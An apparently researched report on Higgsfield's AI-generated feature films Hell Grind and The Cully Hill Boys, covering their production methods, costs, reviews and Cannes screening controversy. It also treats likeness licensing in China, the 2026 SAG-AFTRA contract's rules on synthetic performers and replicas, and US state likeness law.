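Within two months of releasing Arena Zero, Higgsfield had a film more than nine times as long. The full version of *Zephyr*, whose trailer Higgsfield had explained in its guide, came out in between. It seems to have been released on 11 April and to run for nearly 11 minutes. Both details come from VO3 AI's *Higgsfield’s Zephy and Seedance 2.0 Shatter AI Video Limits* (2026), a poor source that wrongly describes the film as a new AI model, "Zephy", able to generate 11 minutes of continuous video. Seedance 2.0 makes clips of about 15 seconds, so a film of that length needs at least 44 of them.

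The same post quotes an unnamed director who made ten minutes of footage "with four directors, in just four days". VO3 AI had already told almost the same story about Arena Zero, and the director's connection to "the first AI-generated series" fits Arena Zero at least as well as *Zephyr*. The blog may have used the same anecdote for two films, so the anecdote is weak evidence of how long either took to make. The method is better documented, at least for the trailer, and Higgsfield combined Soul Cinema and Seedance 2.0 again for its feature.

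### A series that became a feature

*Hell Grind* is a 95-minute action fantasy about four street thieves, Roco, Lulu, Jax and Rein. During a heist, Roco accidentally activates an ancient artefact, and Lulu disappears through a portal to the underworld. Her friends go after her by way of a Tibetan temple and feudal Japan.

Aitore Zholdaskali, who had directed Arena Zero, directed the film and wrote it with Adilkhan Yerzhanov. Yerzhanov's *The Gentle Indifference of the World* had played in Un Certain Regard, a section of the official Cannes programme, in 2018. In a press release published by The Philippine Herald as *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, Higgsfield said the team had 15 directors, cinematographers and editors, with backgrounds in traditional film and in Arena Zero and *Zephyr*. Screen Daily reported that most of them worked together in Almaty and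 the rest joined remotely.

Several of the 15 were credited as directors, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. The title quotes one of them, Mikhail Kumarov, who compared the filmmaker of the future to a manga artist working alone. Another, Adilet Abish, was an in-house director at Higgsfield. He and Zholdaskali later directed *The Cully Hill Boys*, a feature released in August, according to Boykey Sidley (2026) in *Crossed Wires*.

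Creative Bloq reported that the first 25 minutes of Hell Grind were originally meant for a series rather than a feature, and Higgsfield still called them the "first 25-minute episode" in its press release.

### Three thousand words for 15 seconds

The team used Soul Cinema for stills, Soul Cast for synthetic performers and Seedance 2.0 for video. Each prompt was around 3,000 words long and produced about 15 seconds of video. It began with set phrases that specified the style of the shot, the type of camera and lens, and the lighting. The directors asked for natural light because AI video tends to look evenly overlit, which many viewers associate with slop. They also had to tell the model to make objects move with realistic gravity and inertia, with instructions as basic as "no floating props".

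Even so, they discarded most of the video they generated. For the first 25 minutes, Higgsfield counted 16,181 video generations and 253 finished shots, or about 64 generations per shot. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the work had "a feeling of a slot machine". Scenes with several characters were the hardest, and some shots took hundreds of attempts before the characters stood in the right places and the action made sense.

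The finished shots average about six seconds. The two directors who spoke to pjace described a much lower rejection rate than Higgsfield's count implies, with one usable cut from every five to seven generations. They may have been describing a later stage, when the team had learned what worked. Higgsfield's count may also include tests that were never candidates for a particular shot. Arena Zero took 5,000 generations, or 500 per finished minute, compared with 647 per minute for Hell Grind, though the Arena Zero total may consist entirely of stills.

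### How much footage the team generated

Higgsfield published a count for only the first 25 minutes. Two other figures cover the whole film, and they differ by a factor of about four. A journalist who saw the film in New York reported around 100 hours of generated material in Westfield's *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026). Josh Liss of Nebius, which supplies Higgsfield with computing, spoke of 100,000 generations of about 15 seconds each in The AI Summit London's interview *From Script to Screen* (2026). That would total more than 400 hours.

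The table compares them, assuming every generation lasts 15 seconds. The middle row extends the rate of the first 25 minutes to all 95 minutes. The last column applies the $0.30 per second that Higgsfield charged customers for Seedance 2.0.

| Basis | Generations | Raw footage | Minutes generated per finished minute | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours, from the New York journalist | 24,000 | 100 hours | 63 | $108,000 |
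| First-episode rate for the whole film | 61,500 | 256 hours | 162 | $277,000 |
| 100,000 generations, from Nebius | 100,000 | 417 hours | 263 | $450,000 |

The 100-hour figure is possible only if the work became much more efficient. The first episode alone would account for 67 of those hours, leaving about 11 generations for each shot in the remaining 70 minutes. The figure may also come from multiplying 95 minutes by 64, which gives 101 hours. That calculation would be right only if each generation were as long as the shot used in the film.

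Higgsfield put its computing bill at $400,000. At list price, that would buy about 370 hours of Seedance footage, which is closest to the Nebius figure. But Liss had a commercial reason to choose the biggest number, and the bill presumably covers stills as well as video. The ratio of 63 minutes generated for each minute kept is therefore unconfirmed, and the true ratio could easily be more than twice as high.

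Fifteen people could watch even 417 hours in 14 days, at about two hours a day each, on top of writing prompts and editing.

### What $500,000 paid for

Higgsfield gave the total cost as just under $500,000, which works out at about $5,300 per finished minute. Four-fifths of that total went on computing. If the remaining $100,000 had all gone on wages, each of the 15 people would have earned less than $6,700 for the two weeks, or about $476 a day. Higgsfield did not itemise the remainder, so it is unclear whether it covers the script, in-house staff's regular salaries or the finishing work.

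It is also unclear whether Higgsfield spent the $400,000. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggested that the budget reflects what the generations cost, "or would cost", on the platform. A customer would pay that price, but Higgsfield could have paid much less.

At the $500 a minute that Mashrabov had quoted to Asplund, *Hell Grind* would have cost $47,500. It cost more than ten times that, and the computing alone cost more than eight times that. Mashrabov's figure was for commercials, which can avoid the crowded fight scenes that took hundreds of attempts, so the price of a short advertisement is a bad guide to the price of a film.

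AI features can be far cheaper than *Hell Grind*. *Dreams of Violets*, a 75-minute drama about the killing of protesters in Iran, took two months and less than $2,000 to make, according to Fountain 0's *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026). That is less than $27 a minute. Both budgets come from the companies that made the films and may count very different things, particularly people's time.

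Higgsfield called the 14 days a "generation window", and Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the filmmakers had developed the idea and the script over several years. Fifteen people working for 14 days makes 210 person-days, or a little over two for each finished minute. A conventional crew of 105 would work the same number of person-days in two days of shooting. But this total excludes the writing, and perhaps some of the editing and sound.

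### The $50 million comparison

Mashrabov said that a comparable traditional film would cost about $50 million, a hundred times as much. Several outlets repeated the number, and Liss added that such a film would take at least two years "from script to screen". Liss compared those two years with the two weeks spent generating *Hell Grind*, although its script had taken years.

The $50 million is the seller's own estimate. To measure a saving, Higgsfield would need a real budget for the same script, such as bids from a production company and a visual-effects house, or at least a list of similar films with known costs. It published neither with the claim. Mashrabov had earlier quoted $100,000 a minute for conventional commercials, and at that rate 95 minutes would cost only $9.5 million.

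The comparison also assumes that the two films would be equally good. A $50 million production would pay for actors, sets, stunts and months of effects work, and critics found *Hell Grind* weakest in some of the things this money buys, such as believable performances. It is also unlikely that anyone would have put $50 million into this script. In The New World's *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, John Bleasdale wrote that the figure "might be true. Or not."

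A better argument for the film is that it would not otherwise exist. Zholdaskali said that his first traditional feature took him ten years, and that most people who started out with him never got to direct a film. He compared AI to the laptop, which let musicians record albums without a big studio behind them. Half a million dollars is still a lot of money for a beginner, but many more people can raise it than can raise $50 million. His own case doesn't fully test this argument, because he had already made a successful feature before *Hell Grind* and a company paid for the computing.

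### The Cannes screening

Higgsfield showed the film in Cannes during the film festival, but the festival did not select it. Press reports give different dates because they refer to two events. On Saturday 16 May, Higgsfield and a partner, Goldfinch, presented the trailer at a private industry preview at the old port. The full film premiered on Thursday 21 May at the town's Cinéma Olympia.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the film was "debuting at the Cannes Film Festival". Futurism could not find it on the schedule and asked the organisers. A spokesperson replied that it "was not screened as part of the official Festival de Cannes program" (Landymore, *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*).

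Higgsfield encouraged the confusion. No Film School quoted the film's billing as "now screening at the Cannes Film Festival", which was false. Mashrabov was more careful on LinkedIn, writing that the film had premiered "at Cannes", but he added that Cannes had for decades been "the room where new cinema gets legitimized". The director John Washburn replied that a cinema in the same town was not that room.

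After Futurism published its article, Higgsfield said that it had shown the film at the Marché du Film, the rights market held alongside the Cannes festival. This is probably true. *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026), by the editor of the film site JoBlo, who attended by invitation, also describes it as a market screening. But Landymore pointed out that the market has no meaningful selection process and will show almost anything for a fee. A screening there is therefore no evidence of a film's quality. *Dreams of Violets*, by contrast, was an official selection at New York's Tribeca festival.

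Further screenings followed in Culver City, New York and London. The host had to approve each registration for the Culver City showing, according to the invitation, *Hell Grind Premiere presented by Higgsfield AI*.

### What the reviewers saw

Three writers who watched the whole film published detailed accounts. The JoBlo editor saw it in Cannes, the journalist whose review Westfield carried saw it in New York, and Graham Barlow of TechRadar saw it in a London hotel as Higgsfield's guest. Barlow's account was the kindest and the JoBlo editor's the harshest.

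The reviewers broadly agreed that the characters stayed recognisable, which was what Arena Zero had left most in doubt. Barlow (2026), in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, recalled that the films at an AI festival he attended a year earlier had lasted about five minutes. He concluded that Higgsfield had "largely succeeded" in showing that AI can keep characters consistent over a long film. JoBlo's editor, who disliked almost everything else, called the character designs "relatively consistent". These impressions come from a single viewing, but from people with no stake in the company.

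The characters looked the same from shot to shot, but they did not look human. JoBlo's editor could tell from their eyes. Barlow kept trying to work out which famous actors they resembled, and thought one looked too much like Naomi Watts. Mashrabov told him that the lead's face came from a Higgsfield employee. The New York reviewer noticed that Roco held a slice of pizza as if he had never seen one, and found the children creepy.

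That reviewer also described the film's best and worst moments, which come seconds apart. The reviewer felt real sadness when Roco looks at a photograph of the missing Lulu and remembers their childhood in an orphanage. That feeling disappeared when, still in the flashback, Roco and his friends begin to laugh in eerie unison with their eyes wide open.

The voices were less consistent than the faces. Both the New York reviewer and JoBlo's editor heard a character slip into and then out of a British accent. This is probably because the prompts describe each voice in one sentence, which leaves a lot of room for variation between clips.

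Reviewers also criticized the dialogue. Barlow thought it sometimes sounded like a chatbot's idea of film dialogue, and recalled a character who responded to his imminent death with a baffling "Cool!" JoBlo's editor objected to a Black character who ended nearly every sentence with "yo" or "dawg", and suspected that the writers had used AI or machine translation. He thought the film would have worked better in the filmmakers' own language. Higgsfield's communications lead had told Screen Daily that the script was fundamentally human work. Mashrabov admitted to the New York reviewer that AI had written a few short filler moments, which he thought were noticeably weaker.

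Reviewers disagreed most about the action. Barlow found the fights between heroes and villains "genuinely entertaining" and often the strongest part, although none of the action looked real. JoBlo's editor saw jittering motion and fights without weight or choreography, like a long video game cutscene. The story was received slightly better than the dialogue. Barlow thought it mostly held together, and the New York reviewer called it passable. By August, however, Patton (2026) was summarizing the criticism in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* as being of a "nonsensical plot".

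Some of the most hostile articles, by Landymore, The A.V. Club and Bleasdale in The New World, were based on the trailer rather than the full film. Bleasdale also reported that Ed Potton of The Times, who had seen the whole film, told him it was "shit", but still better than Nicolas Winding Refn's *Her Private Hell*. This remark between colleagues is the closest the coverage comes to a verdict from a major newspaper critic.

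Bleasdale called the film a "95-minute sizzle reel", meaning a promotional showcase. His main argument, which doesn't depend on having seen it, is that a company selling video tools has little reason to make a good film, because it needs only one that is cheap and good enough to attract customers. Higgsfield's own position is fairly close to this, since Patton reported that the company doesn't claim to be a film studio and regards its feature films as a way to teach filmmakers.

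The warmest praise came from people with an interest in the film's success. Chuck Russell, the director of *The Mask*, saw early footage and said it was the first time he had found AI characters "charming". He had no creative role in the film, but he runs Neumorphic AI, which had just partnered with Higgsfield. Liss, whose company supplied the computing, said filmmakers new to AI had told him the film "has soul". Abish, one of the directors, said the film had moved him to tears.

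### One episode online

On 28 May, the public could watch only the first episode of the film, about 22 minutes long, on YouTube and Higgsfield's own website, according to Notebookcheck's *“First 95-minute AI movie” with skateboards, demons and plenty of online criticism*. Early comments on YouTube and Reddit were mostly negative. Viewers were impressed by how consistent the characters and settings were, but complained of choppy editing, a weak story and a lack of emotional depth.

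Releasing it this way suited the material, which JoBlo's editor had found divided neatly into segments of about 20 minutes. It also returned *Hell Grind* to its original series format.

Viewers who tried to watch the second episode had to register on Higgsfield's website and say what they wanted to use the service for, such as editing video or images. The site then returned them to the series page, where the episode was still unavailable and they could only sign up for a notification.

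## Influencers license their faces: from the April offer to the August film

Higgsfield also promised in April that influencers could license their faces to AI productions. This plan got further than the promised audience vote. On 5 August 2026 the company premiered *The Cully Hill Boys*, a feature film with AI versions of two mixed martial arts fighters, a livestreamer and a street basketball player. All four had agreed to a likeness licence, a contract that lets a producer use someone's face, body or voice, usually for a fee and within stated limits.

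### The April offer

GamesBeat reported that Higgsfield called its plan an "ethical AI Likeness Licensing framework". Recognisable influencers who signed up would keep full control over which projects they appeared in, earn money on transparent terms, and receive clear credit through the platform. They could star in several productions at once because they would not have to appear in person.

Independent creators would be able to license faces that viewers already knew at an affordable price. Higgsfield told GamesBeat that creators could license anyone who was willing, famous or not, and that the scheme might grow into a marketplace. It pitched the idea partly at influencers who "aren't really the most charismatic in front of the camera", because an AI version could do the acting for them. The company said prominent influencers had already made offers, but it didn't name them or specify rates,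 a minimum fee or the length of a licence.

### Are there influencers in Arena Zero?

No influencer is known to appear in Arena Zero. GamesBeat's headline described a pilot "where influencers are AI film stars", but the article said only that influencers "have a chance to become" AI film stars in the show and others like it. It named nobody whose face was in the pilot.

The launch titles could have used influencers' faces even though Higgsfield said they were entirely AI-generated, because a generated performer can have a real person's face. The lead in *Hell Grind*, for example, has the face of a Higgsfield employee. But Higgsfield would have had good reason to name any well-known influencer whose face appeared in the pilot, since it was trying to recruit influencers in April and the name would have been good advertising.

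### From photographs to a performance

A producer first needs pictures of the person. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese platforms that rent out faces ask for close-ups from the front and side and full-body photographs from the front, side and back. The makers of *MythOS*, a film that combines live actors with AI, also collected expressions. With the actors' consent, they used full-body shots and close-ups to build a "likeness card" for each actor, then generated all the actors' wide and over-the-shoulder shots (Adobe, *Sundance Dispatch*, 2026). The cast of *The Cully Hill Boys* apparently came in only for a scan, Steven Boykey Sidley wrote in the Daily Maverick (2026).

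Higgsfield's Soul ID can then build a character model from the photographs for use in stills. Higgsfield also sells two tools that work on existing footage, Video Face Swap and Character Swap, so one person can supply the face for another's performance.

The voice is a separate problem. In *Hell Grind*, whose characters were invented, a one-sentence description of each voice was too loose to keep an accent steady. A livestreamer's voice also has to match the one his fans already know. The makers of *The Cully Hill Boys* presumably used recordings of the four men, either to guide the video model or to train a voice clone, but accounts of the production don't describe the method.

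The team then generates the film shot by shot. The saved character joins locations and props in a library of assets that prompts can draw on. Patton reported that a single prompt may also cover camera movement, lighting and action. Higgsfield executive Mahi de Silva told Patton that the same prompt would probably lose its visual coherence in another company's tool. De Silva has a product to sell, but the claim is reasonable, since the other tool wouldn't have the saved assets.

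### *The Cully Hill Boys*

The film is an action comedy about struggling East London rappers. To outdo a rival, they steal a boat for a music video, find it full of cash and end up between two crime cartels, according to Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026). Timothy Planagan, who had worked in independent film, wrote the script and had spent years trying to sell it. Zholdaskali and Abish directed it. About half of the 28 crew members had real film experience, according to Boykey Sidley.

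The best-known members of the cast are Israel Adesanya and Quinton "Rampage" Jackson, both former champions of the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC). N3on streams on the video site Kick, and Matt "MK" Kiatipis makes street basketball videos. The cast may include others, because the headline of Variety's exclusive on the deals, carried by WorldPing's *Why Higgsfield Inked Deals for AI Avatars of Streamer N3on*, lists three of the men "and More".

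Higgsfield announced its plan to license influencers' faces in April, a month before *Hell Grind* reached Cannes. Variety suggested that the company had brought in real people "almost in response" to the anger over *Hell Grind*. That may explain how Higgsfield promoted the August film, but not the earlier licensing plan.

The film premiered at The Glasshouse in New York and went online the next day. The PR Net's *Higgsfield AI Premieres "The Cully Hill Boys"* called it the world's first fully AI-generated feature to star licensed AI likenesses. The claim may well be true, but it depends on the word "feature", since China has similar projects in other formats. Before he died, the veteran actor You Benchang authorised an AI short drama to use his face and voice, and an AI version of the actress Qi Wei stars in an animated series.

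### Four times the budget of *Hell Grind*

*The Cully Hill Boys* took four weeks to make and cost $2 million, half of it for computing, Semafor reported. At 110 minutes, the film cost about $18,200 per finished minute. The table compares it with *Hell Grind*, using the costs that Creative Bloq reported.

| | *Hell Grind* | *The Cully Hill Boys* |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 95 minutes | 110 minutes |
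| Budget | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Total cost per minute | $5,300 | $18,200 |
| Computing per minute | $4,200 | $9,100 |
| Everything else per minute | $1,100 | $9,100 |
| Team and time | 15 people, 2 weeks | 28 people, 4 weeks |

Each minute cost about three and a half times as much. Computing costs roughly doubled, and other costs rose more than eightfold. The team may have used more computing because it rejected more shots when a face had to match a real one, but there are no published generation counts to check this.

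A larger crew explains some of that. Twenty-eight people working for 28 days is 784 person-days, compared with 210 for *Hell Grind*. After paying for computing, *Hell Grind* had at most $476 for each person-day. At that rate, the crew of *The Cully Hill Boys* would have cost about $373,000, leaving some $627,000 of the $1 million for the script, the scans, the likeness fees and anything else. This is only a rough guide to what Higgsfield could have paid the four men, and the real fees could be far lower.

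Boykey Sidley, however, wrote that almost all of the $2 million went on computing. If that meant 90%, only $200,000 would have remained for 28 crew members, a screenwriter and at least four minor celebrities. Semafor's figure of half is easier to believe, unless the budget left out staff salaries or the celebrities worked for very little.

### How convincing the film is

Semafor thought the film was a big improvement on the notorious 2023 AI clip of Will Smith eating spaghetti, and noted that the characters had the right number of fingers. But the picture sometimes had an "unrealistic over-polished sheen", and some images were obviously AI-generated. Higgsfield's content lead, Adil Alimzhanov, teaches beginners to look for a similar fault, which he described to Patton as a "plastic look", with skin that is too smooth and lighting that is too perfect.

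Boykey Sidley, who has expertise in digital effects, had the opposite impression. He wrote that he could not have told the film was AI-generated, and that the AI actors looked startlingly like the real men. But he watched only about ten minutes, so he may have missed the bad shots. He still found the film "a bit wooden and a little silly", much like other B-movies of its kind.

The acting was a clearer weakness. In one scene a character takes a violent beating and reacts far too calmly. Semafor blamed poor prompting, which it called the AI-film equivalent of bad acting. This is awkward for someone who has licensed his face, because viewers will see him acting badly in a scene he never played.

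Semafor considered the writing the best part and credited the human screenwriter. But *Hell Grind* also had human writers, and reviewers disliked its dialogue. It may have helped more that Planagan's script had existed for years before Higgsfield took it up.

### The April terms and the August contracts

*The Cully Hill Boys* tested only part of the April plan. Higgsfield had offered to connect influencers with independent creators, but it made this film and signed the performers itself. De Silva told Patton that Higgsfield was "not in the content creation business". If it makes few films of its own, most of the demand for licensed faces will have to come from its customers.

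The contracts seem to meet the promise of control over projects, since each man agreed to this film, but agreeing to a film is not the same as approving its scenes. An actor on set can object before playing something humiliating, whereas a person who has licensed his face may not see the scene until it is finished. This difference matters in a violent story about cash and cartels. Semafor, Patton and Boykey Sidley do not report whether the four could read the script beforehand or veto a shot.

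They also don't report the fees, or whether anyone gets a share of the revenue. Higgsfield could still have kept its promise of "transparent compensation" if it meant transparent to the person signing. But influencers considering an offer have no public rates to compare it with.

Credit is the easiest term to confirm, because Higgsfield named all four influencers in its publicity. It would have gained little by licensing famous faces without naming them. It has no such incentive to name unknown people, so the promise of credit matters more for them. As for starring in several productions at once, *The Cully Hill Boys* is the only Higgsfield film in which any of the four is known to appear.

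The April offer did not cover how long a licence would last or whether a producer could reuse the character model. Boykey Sidley wrote that the men "signed over IP rights" to their likenesses and voices. Taken literally, that would be a permanent transfer and contradict the promise that influencers keep control. But he also called the arrangement licensing, as The PR Net did, so the phrase is probably loose wording.

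A saved character model makes the next film cheaper. After the first scan, a producer could put the same face into a sequel or an advertisement without calling the person back, unless the contract forbids it. Joanne Kuai, in the Lowy Institute's *Losing face?*, argues that a small one-off payment can therefore buy indefinite commercial use. She thinks a fair licence should set the permitted uses and the duration, rule out sensitive uses and make it possible to trace where the face appears. It might also require fresh consent or another payment for continued use.

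Another gap is the use of faces to train AI models. On 21 April, eleven days after announcing its framework, Higgsfield (2026) updated a help page on face data. The page tells ordinary users that the company may train its models on the photographs they upload. Users also give the company a worldwide, royalty-free licence to their uploads. The film contracts may well have had stricter terms, since a UFC champion, unlike a subscriber, can negotiate. The difference matters because a company can delete a character model when a licence ends, but it cannot easily remove a face from a general model already trained on it.

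The same page makes users responsible for getting explicit permission before they upload someone else's face. Higgsfield can remove the content or suspend the account if they don't. That would be a weak safeguard for a marketplace unless the company also checked the permission before anyone generated a film.

There is little sign that such a marketplace opened. According to Angelo (2026, *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers*), Higgsfield updated a tool for AI influencers in October that lets users put invented characters into existing videos.

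### The going rate in China

China already has marketplaces of this kind. They mainly serve makers of microdramas, which are series made for phones, with vertical episodes of about one to three minutes. More than 90% of the 430,000 microdramas released in China in the first eight months of 2026 were AI-generated, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026).

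One reason to pay for a real face is that AI tends to generate the same one repeatedly. *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem* (Lu, 2026) reported that ByteDance's microdrama platform Hongguo told creators in August to stop using near-identical faces in different shows. One viewer had complained that men and women, young and old, all had the same face.

The platforms pay between $15 and $700 for a likeness, according to The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*, which drew on reporting by Rest of World. Producers browse by age, gender and types such as "girl-next-door". The price range is hard to interpret because some prices cover an episode, some a picture and some a whole project. *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026) also gives prices from outside the platforms. The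 dollar amounts below are approximate.

| Whose face | What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown people, in batches of 50 | One drama, with perpetual rights | 200 yuan each ($30) | Tang |
| Dai Zongqi, a working actress | One year of AI short dramas | 500 yuan ($74) | Tang |
| People listed on the platform ActID | One episode | 99–500 yuan ($15–$74) | The Next Web |
| An unknown person | One project | 500–1,500 yuan ($74–$220) | Tang |
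| A minor actor or influencer | One project | 3,000–5,000 yuan ($440–$740) | Tang |

Li reported that professional actors can ask for more, with some listings at 10,000 yuan (about $1,480). These are mostly asking prices, and few people seem to get them. About 300 ActID users had agreed to license their faces, but two productions had licensed only about ten of them. Wang Jinlin, a model in Guilin who joined in May, told Sixth Tone that no studio had asked for her face. Many users of other platforms had also earned nothing. ActID takes 10% of each sale, while platforms typically take about 30%.

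Producers can do without unknown people because they can invent faces instead. Tang puts the cost of a 60-episode AI microdrama at as little as 200,000 yuan. Licensing one lead through ActID for all 60 episodes would cost between 5,940 and 30,000 yuan, or 3% to 15% of that budget, while an invented face costs almost nothing extra. The microdrama company Sanxing told Li that careful prompting and repeated refinement can give invented characters distinctive faces too, so Hongguo's campaign doesn't necessarily force anyone to license a real one. Higgsfield also competes with its own licensing plan by letting customers reserve an invented Soul Cast face for $5.

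A producer who wants a particular celebrity can't substitute someone else. Joey Wang, who became famous in *A Chinese Ghost Story* (1987) and retired from acting in 2004, licensed her younger face to a video game in July. The seven-figure deal specified an age range, limited uses and a fixed term, which media reports put at three years. At the top end, Fortune (2026) reported a $975 million deal involving an AI avatar of the TikTok star Khaby Lame, though that figure was for the whole deal, not one production.

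Dai had no such leverage. When a director wanted to license her face, she received a standard agreement, and the director refused to let her review the terms further. Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Global Times that a single authorisation could cover several productions, let the buyer pass the likeness on to others, or permit AI training. Such terms are more dangerous for unknown people than for stars, who can pay a lawyer to remove them.

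Some American creators also regretted licensing their faces and voices to TikTok's avatar tool for about $500 to $1,000, according to Tech Brew's *Now available to rent*. The Ankler, a Hollywood trade publication, raised the prospect of licensing a face for $15 an episode and warned that other kinds of production might soon come under the same pressure as microdramas.

The influencers Higgsfield was courting in April fall between Joey Wang and Dai. How much they can charge depends on how many viewers their faces bring in. Neither Semafor nor Boykey Sidley gives an audience figure for *The Cully Hill Boys*, so it offers little guidance. An influencer with loyal fans can reasonably ask for a fee per project and a short licence. One with a small following may get an offer closer to the Chinese prices.

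A Shanghai casting agent surnamed Liu advises unknown actors to license their faces. He told Tang that prices will fall further once the market has enough faces, and that only established actors risk losing real roles by licensing too often. Liu works with AI production companies, so he benefits when people sell, but the advice may be sound for someone who wants quick cash and doesn't plan to act. It is much worse for Xing Tang, an extra at the Hengdian studios who hopes to become an actress. If she sold perpetual rights for 200 yuan and later became famous, the producer could keep using her face in that drama without paying her again.

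## What union contracts, likeness law and copyright say about these productions

Higgsfield needed the consent of the four real men it put into *The Cully Hill Boys*, but as far as anyone knows, the makers of *Arena Zero* needed no one's consent, because they invented the faces and generated the voices. Many of the rules on AI performers depend on whether a production uses real people. Some of the strictest apply to studios or advertisers, not to Higgsfield's own films.

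### The 2026 actors' contract

SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, negotiates its main film and television contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios. The current contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members approved it with more than 91% of the vote, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

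The contract calls an invented AI actor a "Synthetic", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). To count as one, a character must be created by generative AI for a role in which the producer has hired no human. It must be meant to pass for a human performer and succeed in doing so. It must not be recognisable as a particular real performer or be voiced by a person.

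Arena Zero's hero seems to fit the definition of a synthetic performer, but Gadgetbyte Nepal's reviewer thought many viewers could not tell the pilot from ordinary animation, and a character who looks animated doesn't pass for a human performer. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer*, a live voice actor was enough to take a character out of this category under the previous contract, and the new definition keeps that condition. The rule would therefore not cover *On This Day... 1776*, which has generated faces but unionised voice actors, though it probably would cover Arena Zero.

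A studio making Arena Zero under this contract would have to notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. It would also have to show that a synthetic performer in a human role brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both a human actor and a digital replica, a computer-made version of a real performer. The two sides did not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said producers usually cite scenes too dangerous or physically impossible for a human, or characters who are themselves artificial.

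Arena Zero's hero is a broke gamer, a part many young actors could play. Saving an actor's wages would probably not count as value to the film, though an arbitrator might disagree. A studio could more easily justify using AI for some of the hero's opponents, if they aren't human.

If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can take it to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned in the role. The union had been expected to ask for a simpler remedy, known as the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, in which studios would pay the missing actor's wages into a fund. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter. The tax would have set a known price for each synthetic performer, while the agreed system leaves the price uncertain and adds roughly a month of bargaining and arbitration. That delay may deter small productions more than the damages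 do, since a team like Arena Zero's may have made all its pictures in three weeks.

The rules on replicas would apply to *The Cully Hill Boys*. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes between employment-based replicas, which are made in connection with a performer's job on a film, often from a scan, and replicas created independently of that job. The four men apparently came in for a scan, so their replicas seem to be employment-based. Under the new contract, a producer must have a business reason for requesting such a scan, restrict access to the replica and protect it from copying. A producer that sells the replica remains responsible for how the buyer treats the performer, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing.

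If another producer later rented Higgsfield's saved model of Israel Adesanya, the contract would probably treat the model as an independently created replica. The producer would then need his consent and owe him at least the union's daily rate. He would also get residuals, the payments actors receive when a production is reused, wherever a live performance would have earned them. The previous contract left the fee for such a replica open to negotiation. The new contract sets a minimum, which the unknown people on China's face-rental platforms don't have.

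The contract gives performers less protection against AI training. A studio that sells recorded performances to an outside company to train a public AI model must tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the deal, but this clause does not require the performers' consent.

None of this binds a company that hasn't signed a union contract. SAG-AFTRA acknowledges in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that it "cannot control companies with whom we don't have a bargaining relationship". Higgsfield is not known to have signed. Even a signatory might face looser terms on a ten-minute web pilot than on a television series. Microdramas from AMPTP companies currently fall under a side agreement with negotiable rates and fewer of the usual conditions, and a production like Arena Zero might too.

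The union has more power over its own members. Its Global Rule One forbids them to work for producers who have not signed a union contract. Quinton Jackson, who acted in the 2010 film *The A-Team*, could be a member, but it is less clear whether licensing a face counts as working for a producer.

### Lost work and licensing income

Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that many members fear severe job losses for working-class actors if studios widely adopt replicas and synthetics. In the contract, the studios acknowledged the "potential impact on employment" when a synthetic takes a role that a human would otherwise play.

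Higgsfield responds that licensing creates income, since people can earn from productions without attending them. That is true of *The Cully Hill Boys* if the four men were paid, but no one is known to have been paid for the use of their face in Arena Zero, which used no voice actors. The union also prefers licensed replicas to synthetic performers. Crabtree-Ireland pointed out that the two can do much the same things, but performers must consent to replicas and are paid for them.

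The two sides are largely talking about different people. Licensing mainly benefits people whose faces already attract viewers, while the actors with the most to lose play small parts that a producer can fill with invented faces. Higgsfield also promised influencers that they could star in several productions at once. That would be good for the influencer, but one person could then fill roles that might otherwise have gone to several.

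The number of jobs lost is harder to estimate. An AI-generated film displaces actors only if someone would otherwise have made it with them. The script of *The Cully Hill Boys* had gone unsold for years, so the AI version may not have replaced another film, and it gave work to a crew of 28. Jobs are at greater risk when a studio uses the same method for a series it would have made anyway. A fall in total screen employment would not by itself show that AI was replacing workers, because studios also cut jobs when they order fewer series or move filming abroad.

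### Likeness law in California and New York

State law applies even to companies without union contracts. California's Civil Code lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. New York's Civil Rights Law has a similar rule for advertising and trade. These laws are harder to apply to films than to advertisements, because free-speech protections allow filmmakers to portray real people in many circumstances. Higgsfield had the men's consent, so it did not have to test the limits of those protections.

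Arena Zero raises a likeness problem only if one of its invented faces resembles a real person. That can happen by accident, as with the *Hell Grind* character who reminded TechRadar's reviewer of Naomi Watts. An accidental resemblance supports a weaker claim than a deliberate copy, particularly under a law that requires knowing use.

Since 1 January 2025, California and New York have also restricted contract terms that let a company use a person's digital replica in place of work they would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating the deal nor a union contract covering replicas.

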